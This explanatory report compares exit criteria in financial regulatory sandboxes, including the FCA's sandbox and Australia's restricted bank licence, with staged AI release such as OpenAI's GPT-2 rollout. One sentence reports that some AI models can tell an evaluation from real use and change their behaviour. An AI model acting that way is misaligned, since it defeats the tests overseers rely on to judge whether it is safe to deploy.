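# When a product may leave supervised testing: exit criteria in regulatory sandboxes and in staged AI release

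## What it means to leave a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a product on real users for a limited time, with some rules relaxed and extra safeguards added. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened the first in June 2016. Other countries soon copied it, and the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. Regulators in health care and energy have run similar schemes.

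Exit is the end of supervised testing, and a graduate is a firm or product that then enters the open market. An exit criterion is a condition that the firm or product must meet before the limits of the test are removed.

### Why regulators built sandboxes, and how a test runs

A start-up that wants to sell financial advice usually needs authorisation, which it has to pay for before it knows whether anyone wants the product. Established firms worry instead that the regulator will punish them later for trying something new. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the feasibility study behind the British scheme, estimates that such uncertainty increases the time to reach the market by about a third and lowers company valuations by about 15%. The FCA took both figures from studies of medical technology and drug companies, so they are only a rough guide to finance.

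Regulators also wanted evidence that documents could not provide. *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox* (Jeník and Duff, 2020) describes PolicyPal, a start-up whose software read people's insurance policies and pointed out gaps in their cover. The tool might help customers or leave them exposed to risks they thought they had insured. The regulator had an insurance professional review the same policies in person, found that the software picked up similar gaps, and approved the product for launch.

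To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm submits a testing proposal, which the FCA checks against criteria including real novelty, a likely benefit to consumers and a need for a live test. The firm and the FCA then agree on the test's limits, safeguards and measures of success. The firm reports to the FCA during the test and, at the end, submits a final report on what it tested and found. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains that every firm must also have an exit plan for closing the test at any point with little harm to customers.

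How a firm leaves a sandbox depends a good deal on how the regulator let it in. In the British sandbox, a firm without a licence typically gets a restricted authorisation, a licence that permits the activity only up to set limits. To go beyond those limits, the firm must apply to have them lifted, and the FCA must decide whether to do so. A firm that already holds a licence may instead get a waiver of a particular rule, which is a form of derogation, or a no-action letter, in which the regulator says it does not intend to act against the test while agreed conditions hold. The letter's protection ends with the test, and the firm returns to the ordinary rules without any ruling on the product.

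Sandbox tests are short. The World Bank found that they last from two weeks to two years, though Jeník and Duff cite a Brazilian framework that allows three. A deadline prevents weak business models from continuing indefinitely under special treatment, but it also means that some tests end before they have produced enough evidence.

### Four kinds of exit

Most people think of leaving a sandbox as the firm gaining full permission. The regulator grants a licence, or lifts the limits on an existing one, and the firm sells the product under the same law as its competitors. Jeník and Duff report that all the successful graduates of the FCA's sandbox had left this way, under a licensing regime that already existed. Regulators elsewhere may attach exemptions to their approval or require the firm to work with a licensed partner.

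Sometimes a product works but existing law does not provide for it. The remedy is then to change the rule permanently, which also frees competitors that never ran a test. Rule-making is slow, so a firm can finish testing before there is a licence to apply for. Brazil's three-year sandbox period is meant to allow time for the rule to change, and Kenya's Capital Markets Authority can authorise a firm to operate temporarily until the regulation exists. The Saudi central bank's *Stage (4) Exit the Regulatory Sandbox* sets a target of 12 months for the bank to clarify the licensing requirements for a new business model.

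A firm can also leave a sandbox through expiry, when the testing period lapses, or withdrawal, when it decides not to continue. A Saudi firm that gives up on a full licence must still submit an exit report and carry out its exit strategy, so the regulator learns something from a product that never reached the market.

Forced closure is the fourth kind of exit, and the grounds for it vary between regulators. According to Development Asia (2019), a knowledge platform of the Asian Development Bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore can end a test early if the firm breaches a condition. It can also do so over a flaw whose risks outweigh the product's benefits, but as Development Asia words the rule, the firm must acknowledge that it cannot fix the flaw in time, which gives the firm some say in its own closure. The CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, does not require this acknowledgement.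 It can stop a test whose risks outweigh its benefits if nobody can mitigate those risks during the testing phase, and it can order the firm to stop doing business immediately.

### Finished, safe or viable

Saying that a product passed its sandbox test may mean that the test finished, that the product is safe, or that the business can survive. Each of these implies very little about the others.

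Jeník and Duff write that a successful test "means that the test ran as planned", and that the firm may then sell the product only if it wants to proceed and the regulator thinks the product is fit for the market. A firm can therefore truthfully advertise that it completed a sandbox even when no regulator has endorsed its product.

Safety is harder to establish, partly because tests are small. Suppose 500 customers use a product and none comes to harm. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 0.6%, or about 6,000 people among a million customers. Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. The FCA's founding study describes a hypothetical test of automated investment advice in which human advisers review each recommendation before any trade goes through. If customers do well, they have done so with an adviser checking the software, and the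 adviser may be gone after the exit. The useful figure from such a test is how often the adviser had to step in.

Sandboxes also measure viability, though it concerns the firm more than the regulator. In the first year of the British scheme, one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up, and the FCA listed this among its indicators of success. It was fair to count this as a success for the exit plan, but it is not evidence of whether the product would have hurt anyone.

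### Staged release and deployment gates

Companies that build AI models face a similar choice and mostly make it themselves. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available to successively larger groups. The last stage is general availability, when any customer may use it. A deployment gate is a decision point before the developer releases the model to more people, which it does only if stated conditions hold.

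*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes such a gate from the policy of the AI company Anthropic. The policy sets levels of dangerous ability in advance, called capability thresholds. Anthropic may deploy a model if tests show that it is sufficiently far below them, or if it has passed a threshold and the required safeguards are in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the basis of a written report. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with a trust that has a part in the company's governance.

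No such policy existed when OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at a staged release, in 2019.

### GPT-2: a release in four steps

GPT-2 is a language model that can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced it in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full one, along with the training data and code, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

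The decision drew immediate criticism. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought the release strategy "could have been much better" and objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence.

OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Each version was more powerful than the last, but anyone could download it as soon as it came out. Only a few research partners got the larger versions early, and this early access was closer to a sandbox.

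During the nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into low-skilled actors, people able to build a malicious tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They found people discussing misuse, mostly soon after the first press coverage, but no sign that those people could carry it out. They acknowledged that the best-funded groups are the hardest to observe. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied how readers respond to the model's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it has and whether software can detect its output.

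Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In August OpenAI had estimated that an effective detector of GPT-2's text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but by November its own was about 95% accurate, which the company judged too low for the detector to work alone. OpenAI released the full model despite both findings.

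The deciding factor in OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model was how it compared with what was already public. OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The increase from the August version looked small, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models that autumn.

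These are sensible reasons to think that one more step would add little harm, but they don't show that the model was safe. A developer who always compares the next version with the last one can add a lot of risk through a series of small increases. Comparison with rivals also lowers the standard for release whenever a less cautious developer publishes first.

### Five questions for every exit

A bank licence and a language model have little in common as products, so it helps to compare how they leave supervised testing by asking the same questions about each: who decides, by what criterion, on what evidence, at what scale of exposure, and what can be reversed afterwards.

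OpenAI alone decided how to release GPT-2. In the British sandbox, the firm decides whether to launch and the FCA decides whether to lift any restrictions. Several proposals would give outsiders a role in AI releases. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after a critical report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have public bodies such as national AI safety institutes administer tiered access.

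Exit criteria are most useful when they are written down before the results arrive. Jeník and Duff want success criteria in the testing plan, and Taiwan's financial regulator requires benchmarks there, although applicants set them. OpenAI published a list of factors it had weighed, including ease of use, demand and the likelihood of replication, but did not say what level of any factor would stop a release. It came closest in August, when it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it was then releasing, could change the plan.

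Much depends on who produces the evidence. Kenya lets the firm write its own exit report, while Bahrain uses an independent auditor. For AI models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases, in which the developer explains why a system is safe enough to deploy, but leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. According to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report 2026, carried by the news agency AAP, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This is a weakness in testing AI models that does not arise when testing insurance software.

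Scale means how many people the product can reach during the test and how many it can reach the day after the test ends. The FCA limits each firm with a restricted authorisation to the volumes in its testing plan. OpenAI did not cap the number of GPT-2 users at any stage. It released progressively stronger versions instead, so what it learned from one version concerned a weaker product than the next.

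The form of release matters most when a developer wants to reverse it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks access to AI systems from fully closed to fully open. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and revoke their access, and the restricted releases of 2026 relied on this ability. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the file of learned parameters, the developer can hardly track them, and users can remove the safety controls. An attempt to release a model gradually can also fail, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later. A financial regulator can revoke a licence and make a firm refund its customers, but OpenAI had no equivalent way to reverse any of the four steps in its release of GPT-2.

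## The UK financial sandbox: final reports and lifted restrictions

The FCA does most of its checking before a sandbox test begins. By then, a firm knows how many customers it may serve, who at the FCA will monitor the test and how it must shut down the product if something goes wrong. The firm knows much less about what result would persuade the FCA to remove the limits.

### From application to full permission

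According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the sandbox team first takes two or three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment. A firm rejected at this stage cannot appeal. A panel of senior staff considers the remaining applications, usually within 8 to 12 weeks. Each accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare its test.

A firm without a licence must also apply for a restricted authorisation. Like any other applicant, it has to meet the FCA's threshold conditions, the minimum standards for regulated financial business, including competence and financial strength. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the regulator applies these standards in proportion to the planned test. It then attaches legally binding limits to the licence, for example on the number or type of customers. The FCA reported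 in 2017 that many firms hoping to underwrite insurance could not meet the initial requirements for an insurer, even for a small test. They could instead sell policies underwritten by an established company.

The case officer and the firm also agree on safeguards specific to the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or give the customer an interest-free loan of 95% of its value. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital so it could keep its promises if several houses failed to sell. Retail customers keep their ordinary rights during the test. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme covers them if the firm fails.

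In the FCA's application guide, the exit plan covers how the firm would wind down a test that had to end early, including what it would do about customers who already had the product and how it would handle their claims. A separate question covers what the firm intends to do after a test that runs its course.

Tests normally last about six months, and the firm then has three months to submit its final report. To remove the limits on its licence, it must also apply for a "variation of permission", a formal change to what the licence allows.

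Laka, a bicycle insurance start-up, went through the whole sequence. Its customers paid at the end of each month, and the price depended on the group's claims. For the test, Laka capped the monthly price so that nobody could face an unlimited bill after a bad month. By April 2019 it had an unrestricted licence and was selling on a larger scale. A price cap is easy to keep after leaving the sandbox because it protects each customer in the same way however many there are.

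An established bank may have no restrictions for the regulator to lift. Large firms that already held licences offered their products to more customers after a successful test. In those cases the firm made the final decision on release, much as it would have without a sandbox.

### No published pass mark

The FCA tells firms that they can apply to remove their restrictions "if your test has been successful", and its *Regulatory Sandbox explainer video transcript* also refers to "a successful test". The FCA does not define success in either place. Its default standards say that tests should have enough time and customers to produce "statistically relevant data", but they set no minimum sample, error rate or confidence level.

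Each firm must propose measures of success in its testing plan. The application guide suggests using cost, time, customer surveys and interviews. It also lists favourable and unfavourable signs for every entry criterion, so applicants can see roughly how the FCA will judge their applications, but there is no such list for exit.

Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), based on interviews with several participants, found that firms could largely choose what to measure in their tests, such as the number of sign-ups or how easy customers found the service. The FCA was also willing to consider small changes to the measures and testing plans. The measures normally reflected commercial aims rather than regulatory requirements, so a firm could meet all its targets and still have little evidence about the risk to customers.

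Some tests produced better evidence, such as the trial by HSBC and a start-up called Pariti of an app that used automatic rules to help people save. The firms worked with the FCA's behavioural economists beforehand to make sure the findings would be statistically significant. Users saved about 30% more than they had in the same month a year earlier, and about 20% more than similar groups outside the trial. The second comparison is more useful because it allows for anything that made everyone save more that year. However, it still measures only the product's benefit, and a savings app could raise average savings while pushing a few users into overdraft.

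No single pass mark could determine when every product in the sandbox is ready, because the FCA has supervised tests of products as different as bicycle insurance, bonds recorded on a blockchain and an app through which people on benefits pay their rent. But the FCA could set a pass mark for each test and publish it with the result. At present it promises to keep firms' proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare what a firm set out to show with what it found.

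The threshold conditions are the closest thing to a general exit standard. They are demanding, but they mainly concern the firm, and a competent, solvent firm can still sell a poor product.

Deloitte found that exit was the stage firms understood least. Many had received an official exit date, but a few had no clear "graduation day" or were still dealing with the sandbox team after submitting their final report. One blockchain start-up said it had sent in its report but had not yet moved to the FCA's normal supervisors. Unclear exits were more common in the earliest cohorts (groups of firms that enter the sandbox together) and among firms whose products fell into a legal grey area. Deloitte spoke to too few firms to say how common the problem was. The FCA's current instructions partly address it by setting a deadline for the final report and naming the application that should follow.

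The FCA has also acknowledged that it could say more about evidence. In *Innovation Insights*, published in April 2026, it says it plans to be clearer about what it wants to see in testing and to test more firms in groups so that it can compare their results. It has started with stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value against ordinary money.

### Taking the adviser out of automated advice

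Automated advice software asks about a customer's finances and recommends what to do. It can be cheap because it needs no human adviser, but in most of the early sandbox tests the FCA had qualified advisers check the output, a safeguard that the firm eventually wants to drop.

In one test from the FCA's 2017 report, an experienced adviser was present when the automated advice was given and could correct a recommendation before the customer received it. The firm could then use the correction to improve the algorithm. Another firm tried to automate the whole process. Its customers filled in an online questionnaire and automatically received a report with recommendations. An adviser then checked the report, and the firm told customers not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

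The two-message design has an advantage as an experiment because the firm keeps a record of exactly what the software would have told customers without help. However, people may ignore the warning, and someone who moved a pension after the first message would have acted on unchecked advice. An adviser in the room can prevent that, and may also notice an illness or a divorce that the questionnaire missed. But each correction to the algorithm makes the earlier results less relevant to the version the firm will sell.

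The FCA did not report how often the advisers in these tests had to step in, or how rare such interventions would have had to be before the firm could manage without them. To gather evidence that it could manage without them, a firm would have to stop changing the algorithm and then count serious errors over many cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously unsuitable, it would need about 3,000 checks without finding one. If it found a single serious error, it would need about 4,700 checks in total. A small live test is unlikely to include that many customers, but the firm could also run the software on old client files and compare its answers with the advice that people gave at the time.

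The firm would also need to know how well the adviser checks recommendations, because an adviser who has seen hundreds of sound ones may begin to approve them out of habit. The firm could measure this by inserting recommendations with known faults. If the adviser catches 80% of those and corrects 20 of every 1,000 real recommendations, about 25 of every 1,000 real ones are probably faulty.

Demanding perfection from the software would be unreasonable, since human advisers make mistakes and many people cannot find advice at a price they are willing to pay. A fairer test would have an independent expert grade recommendations from the software and from advisers without knowing which was which. The expert should look separately at customers with unusual circumstances, since a good average can hide serious errors among a small group.

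Even this would leave a gap for products that take years to cause harm. The company 1825, part of the Standard Life group, used the sandbox to test automated advice for people approaching retirement. Someone who follows bad advice and draws on a pension too quickly may not discover the mistake for a decade or more. An adviser can judge whether the advice looks suitable when it is given, but a six-month test is too short for anyone to observe the outcome. The British government faces the same problem in designing a provisional licence for new financial firms. Its paper *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* says the licence is unlikely to suit products whose harms may well emerge only after the licence expires.

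A firm could remove the adviser gradually by moving from checking every recommendation to checking a random sample. It could return to full checking if errors increased. Utah's prescription pilot takes a similar stepwise approach to human review.

More recently, Count Finance used the sandbox to test an app that gives fully automated advice on savings and investments. The test examined the accuracy, reliability and legal compliance of the advice, as well as the firm's internal controls. These are more relevant to safety than the number of people who sign up. The FCA's short account of the test includes no error rate, so readers cannot tell how well the software did.

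### A narrow entrance

The FCA has become much more selective about which firms it admits to the sandbox. The figures below come from the FCA's freedom-of-information response, *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), which covers the period since 2016. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
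| First cohort (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Fifth cohort (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The latest share may rise, because some decisions were still pending when the FCA compiled the figures. *Innovation Insights* reports an acceptance rate of 13% for the calendar year 2025. That year, the FCA received 194 applications in total for the sandbox and Innovation Pathways, a service that explains how the rules apply to new products. Of these, 49% were for the sandbox.

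The FCA often rejects budgeting tools, payment services and buy-now-pay-later loans because they are no longer new, and may direct the firms to ordinary support. It also rejects applicants whose testing plans are weak. A rejection therefore does not usually mean that the FCA thinks a product is dangerous. But the screening affects how to read the sandbox's results, because the firms that enter are better prepared than those that do not.

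Many accepted firms never run a test. The FCA counted 50 firms as accepted into the first two cohorts, but nine of them could not go ahead, some because they failed to secure a partner. Banks also refused accounts to some participants. In a review of its first ten years of innovation work, the FCA reported that only 44% of the wholesale firms accepted into the sandbox had tested their product. The share was 25% among firms that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens.

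### What became of the firms

In October 2017 the FCA reported that 75% of the first cohort had completed testing, which is 18 of the 24 firms in the later count. About 90% of those firms were moving toward a wider launch, and most firms with a restricted authorisation had since received a full one. One firm had used its exit plan.

The FCA also reported that about a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort had significantly changed their business model before launch. It counted this as a success, and it probably was one for the firms, which had found out what did not work while they were still small. But if a firm changes its product substantially after the test, the final report is harder to use as evidence for an exit decision, because it describes a product that customers will never buy. Most of the evidence still applies if the firm has only changed its price, but not if it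 has changed how it chooses investments.

By April 2019, 47 firms had completed testing. The FCA found that 76% of the first cohort were still active in the UK about two years after their tests, compared with 57% of the firms rejected from that cohort. This 19-point gap could be due to chance, because with only 24 firms accepted and 45 rejected, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

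The comparison would be hard to interpret even with many more firms. The FCA asks applicants whether they have enough money and staff to get through authorisation and the test, and firms with money and staff are more likely to survive anyway. The FCA says it cannot know how each firm would have done without its help.

The same difficulty affects figures on funding. The FCA's ten-year review cites an independent study that found sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and raised 15% more on average. Some of this may be a real effect of the sandbox. Participants told Deloitte that acceptance was a "badge of honour" that made them more credible with investors, and a full licence removes a legal risk that investors dislike. However, investors and the FCA may be picking the same promising firms. A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing early entrants with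 firms admitted later, since both groups had passed the FCA's screening. The comparison would still only measure how attractive firms were to investors, who can profit from a product that is bad for its customers.

Other measures of success are looser. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* reports that 60% of the firms that completed testing made "positive progress". This category includes funding, partnerships, product launches and industry recognition, so a firm could count without launching a product.

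A firm's survival is weak evidence of whether it caused harm, because a firm that mis-sells a product can stay open for years, and one that shuts down in an orderly way and returns its customers' money may have harmed nobody.

The public record contains few enforcement actions against sandbox graduates. The screening and safeguards may have worked, or most of the firms may have stayed too small to attract attention. The FCA's published measures mostly concern completion, licensing, funding and survival, so they cannot show which explanation is right. In 2019 the FCA promised to collect more information from the firms it supports and to follow them over time. It already publishes the names of accepted firms, which a researcher could match with enforcement notices and Ombudsman decisions. The number of upheld complaints per 1,000 customers, compared between graduates and similar firms that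 never entered the sandbox, would be a better measure of the quality of exit decisions than any of the survival figures.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA now runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for financial firms that want to deploy AI systems. In September 2025 it planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation at the end. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026) lists Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS among the eight firms in the second group. The group's projects include helping people choose investments, explaining credit scores and detecting money laundering.

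QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK* reports that the FCA wants firms in this scheme to get past "perpetual pilots", in which a company keeps experimenting with AI but never puts it into regular use. An FCA official said the regulator defines an AI system broadly, to include the model, the setting in which the firm will use it, the firm's governance, any human review, the evaluation methods, and the controls on inputs and outputs.

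This definition would have helped with the automated-advice tests. If the human reviewer is part of the system, removing the reviewer creates a different system, and good results with a reviewer are only partial evidence of how the software would perform without one. A firm that wanted to drop the reviewer would have to test again.

The FCA has so far published advice from the scheme but no overall results. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice, some of them from AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a report from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the guidance as a way to help firms apply the existing rules to AI. The second group is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Barclays, Lloyds and UBS already hold licences, so they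 will probably decide for themselves whether their systems are ready.

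## Australia's restricted bank licence: two closures and a stricter test

In 2018, Australia's bank regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), wrote a general standard for when new banks could leave its restricted licence. It made the standard much stricter three years later. The FCA has never published a general standard for leaving its sandbox.

From May 2018, APRA let start-ups operate as banks under tight limits for up to two years before they met the full requirements. The scheme worked like a sandbox, though it was not called one. APRA decided at the end whether to lift the limits, as with the FCA's restricted authorisations. Two of the banks whose limits were lifted, Xinja and Volt, later closed.

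### The 2018 rules

Australian law calls a bank an authorised deposit-taking institution (ADI), so the scheme's licence was the "Restricted ADI" licence. APRA wanted more competition in banking, but start-ups often could not raise the money to build a bank until investors believed they would get a licence. APRA's *Licensing* (2018) says that a firm could use the restricted licence to signal to investors that it had a credible plan.

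A restricted bank could hold no more than A$2 million in total deposits, according to the National Law Review, and had to tell every customer that its licence was restricted. Bright Law's *APRA consults on Restricted ADI licence* reports that APRA's 2017 proposal also included a cap of A$250,000 per depositor, so eight customers at that cap would have brought a bank to its total limit.

In return, APRA asked for less capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It had proposed a minimum of A$3 million plus the cost of winding up the bank, but the final version replaced the wind-up costs with a "resolution reserve". APRA expected applicants with more than A$100 million in assets to apply directly for a full licence.

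To get the full licence, a restricted bank had to show that it was ready to meet all of APRA's ordinary rules on capital, liquidity, governance and risk. If it could not do so within two years, it had to leave the industry. APRA would grant short extensions only in exceptional circumstances.

The rules required little banking. APRA's *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2026), a page that collects the scheme's consultations, still includes the original explanation that restricted banks "would not be expected to be actively conducting banking business" during the restricted period. They were supposed to spend the time hiring staff, building systems and raising money. A firm could therefore reach the end of its test with policies, a board and working software, but almost no evidence of whether it could lend profitably.

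Another weakness was the size of the final step, from a limit of A$2 million in deposits to a licence with no such limit. During the 2017 consultation, one respondent suggested a three-year scheme with a middle phase, in which a bank could grow beyond its first restrictions before getting the full licence. Another respondent, citing how often start-ups fail, asked for more attention to capital and liquidity. APRA kept the two-phase design, partly because it thought a fixed period gave certainty and made it easier to remove firms that were not ready.

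### Xinja: deposits without loans

Xinja received its restricted licence in December 2018, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and its full licence in September 2019. In January 2020 it launched a savings account that paid 2.25% interest, when the central bank's main rate was 0.75%. Savers deposited hundreds of millions of dollars within months.

A bank normally covers the interest on its deposits by lending the money at a higher rate, but Xinja had no established lending business. At the opening rate, it paid A$2.25 million a year in interest on each A$100 million in the account. If Xinja kept that money in safe assets that earned about 0.75%, it lost A$1.5 million a year before staff costs, and each new customer increased the loss. The central bank then cut its rate to 0.25% in March 2020, which reduced what safe assets could earn.

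Xinja stopped opening new savings accounts that month and later lowered the rate it paid. It had announced a A$433 million investment from a Dubai company, but the money did not arrive. In December 2020 Xinja said it would return all deposits and give up its licence. APRA confirmed in February 2021 that it had revoked the licence, as FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank's licence as restricted ADI* records. Depositors got all their money back, and the shareholders, some of whom had invested through crowdfunding, bore the loss.

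RegTech Africa blames the collapse on Xinja's high savings rates. These sped it up, but a bank can survive paying savers 2.25% if borrowers pay it 4%. A test that required Xinja to make some loans first would have shown whether it could find those borrowers.

### Volt: a bank that ran out of investors

Volt was the first restricted bank to get a full licence. According to Mondaq, this happened in January 2019, eight months after Volt received its restricted licence, so it had used a third of the time available. It had not yet opened to the general public then.

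Volt lasted longer than Xinja and did begin to offer home loans. But a young bank spends heavily on technology and staff long before its loans earn enough to cover the cost, and Volt depended on repeated investment. In June 2022 it failed to raise the capital it needed, announced that it would close, and returned roughly A$100 million to its depositors. Like Xinja's depositors, they lost nothing, and neither closure required the Financial Claims Scheme, the government's protection for deposits in failed banks.

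Both banks met the 2018 exit criterion, but they closed for different reasons. Xinja's business had a flaw that a regulator could have seen on the day it granted the licence. Volt's problem was partly unforeseeable, because nobody in January 2019 could have known how willing investors would be to fund it in mid-2022.

### What APRA changed in 2021

APRA announced a review of its licensing in August 2020, four months before Xinja said it would close, so the closure cannot have prompted the review. APRA published its proposals on 18 March 2021 and finalised them that August with few changes. In its March announcement, APRA (2021) said its existing approach needed to focus more on whether new banks could last and less on "the short-term ambition of receiving a licence".

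The most important clause now required a restricted bank to achieve a limited launch of both a deposit product and "an income-generating asset product", which for most banks means some kind of loan, before getting a full licence. Under this rule, Xinja could not have got its full licence until it had started to lend. The rule would also have tested its deposit-taking and lending together. A bank that has made even a few hundred loans knows something about what it costs to find borrowers, how many of them pay on time and whether its systems record the payments correctly.

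A limited launch also provides only partial evidence about a bank's prospects. Under a cap of A$2 million, a bank can show that its loan product works but can hardly show that it would be profitable at scale. Early losses may understate later ones, because the bank can choose its first borrowers carefully and most loans that default take longer than a few months to do so.

The second change set out more clearly how much capital a new bank needed at each stage. Of the changes, it comes closest to addressing Volt's problem. A bank with a larger reserve has longer to find investors and can start to close while it still has the money to do so properly. However, no capital rule can guarantee that anyone will invest when the reserve runs down.

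New banks also had to plan further ahead for their own closure. APRA already required an exit plan in 2018, but Finextra's *Australia to impose tighter restrictions on new challenger banks* reports that the plan now had to consider returning deposits as an option. Xinja had just shown that a bank could do this, and planning for it became a condition of entry for others.

Finally, APRA promised to supervise new banks more closely after licensing, recognising that a start-up does not become an established bank as soon as it gets a full licence. Under the 2018 design, APRA had supervised banks most closely when they had at most A$2 million in deposits at risk.

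Volt closed ten months after APRA finalised these rules, but its closure is little evidence of whether they work. Volt had held its full licence since January 2019 and never had to pass the new launch test. It might well have passed anyway, because it eventually offered both savings accounts and loans.

### Did the system fail?

There is a reasonable case that the licensing framework did not fail when Xinja and Volt closed. A regulator whose licensed banks never close is probably rejecting some good applicants. Neither closure cost depositors or taxpayers anything, and the losses fell on investors who had chosen to take the risk. APRA's *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions*, published in July 2025, likewise concludes that the framework as a whole supported new entry while holding new banks to suitably robust standards.

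According to the same paper, APRA had granted seven restricted licences since 2018, and five of those firms had gone on to a full licence. Two of the five then left the industry, and these must be Xinja and Volt. Another 12 banks got full licences directly, and four of them had also left. The exit rates were therefore 40% and 33%, but with so few banks the difference is not meaningful. The direct group also included branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks, which face different problems from start-ups.

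So it would be unfair to say that the restricted route produced unusually fragile banks. But the good outcome for depositors is weaker evidence for the 2018 exit criterion than it looks. Xinja could repay its savers within weeks largely because it had lent out so little of their money, which was also why it was unprofitable. A bank that had put the same deposits into 25-year home loans would have to find a buyer for the loans, perhaps at a discount, before it could repay everyone. When APRA required banks to start lending before they got a full licence, it made its test more informative but also made a later closure harder, so it had good reason to strengthen the rules on exit plans at the same time.

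Depositors were also protected by capital requirements, liquid assets and the exit plan, none of which depended on the decision to lift the limits. These safeguards worked even though the judgement that Xinja was ready for the open market had been wrong. If a regulator has a good exit plan, a wrong decision will do little harm even when the exit criterion is poor.

### What the stricter test cost

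A bank that must show its whole business in operation first has to hire lending staff and set up credit checks, payment connections and a deposit system, and it must pay for all of them while its income is tiny. If it lent out the full A$2 million in deposits and earned five percentage points more than it paid savers, it would make A$100,000 a year, which might cover one employee.

The rules also changed for firms that already held a restricted licence. IN1Bank, the only restricted bank in Australia in early 2021, received an extension of its licence. FX News Group reports that APRA attributed the extension to the pandemic and to APRA's own revised approach, both outside the firm's control. The extension was fair to IN1Bank, but it shows that a regulator that raises its standard during a test may also have to extend the deadline.

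By July 2025, APRA had received no application for a restricted licence in more than four years. The last one had therefore arrived before the stricter test was final, so APRA learned very little about how the test affected the quality of applicants. It is unclear whether the test stopped firms from applying, because Xinja's closure had also given investors a reason to stay away, and APRA had announced its proposals several months before finalising them.

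APRA also found that firms struggled to raise money even after they had received the restricted licence or launched a product. These milestones were supposed to reassure investors, but apparently did not reassure them enough.

### The end of the restricted licence

In July 2025, APRA asked whether it should abolish the restricted route. The Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA, 2025) argued for keeping it, with a period longer than two years, capital requirements that rose in stages and a gradual expansion of the products a bank could offer. This gradual expansion resembles the middle phase that APRA chose not to adopt in 2018.

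Firms that had been through the scheme mostly disagreed. According to APRA's *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework* (2026), they had found it hard to maintain enough capital over the two years and wanted a shorter process. Both sides were responding to the same problem, which is that a longer test gives a bank more time to prove itself, but the bank spends its investors' money throughout. A staged scheme only helps if each stage lets the bank earn noticeably more than the last.

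APRA decided in May 2026 to end the restricted licence route, and it released the final version of its new framework on 10 November. All applicants based in Australia now face the same criteria. Under APRA's May draft, they must meet the criteria within 12 months of applying, and APRA will publish its refusals as well as its approvals.

APRA's draft *Banking (authorisation criteria) determination* (2026) is far more specific than the 2018 rules. An applicant needs capital of A$15 million or nine months of forecast operating costs, whichever is greater. It must also have a credible plan to stay above a lower floor for two years after licensing. For a start-up, this floor is usually the greater of A$10 million and six months of costs.

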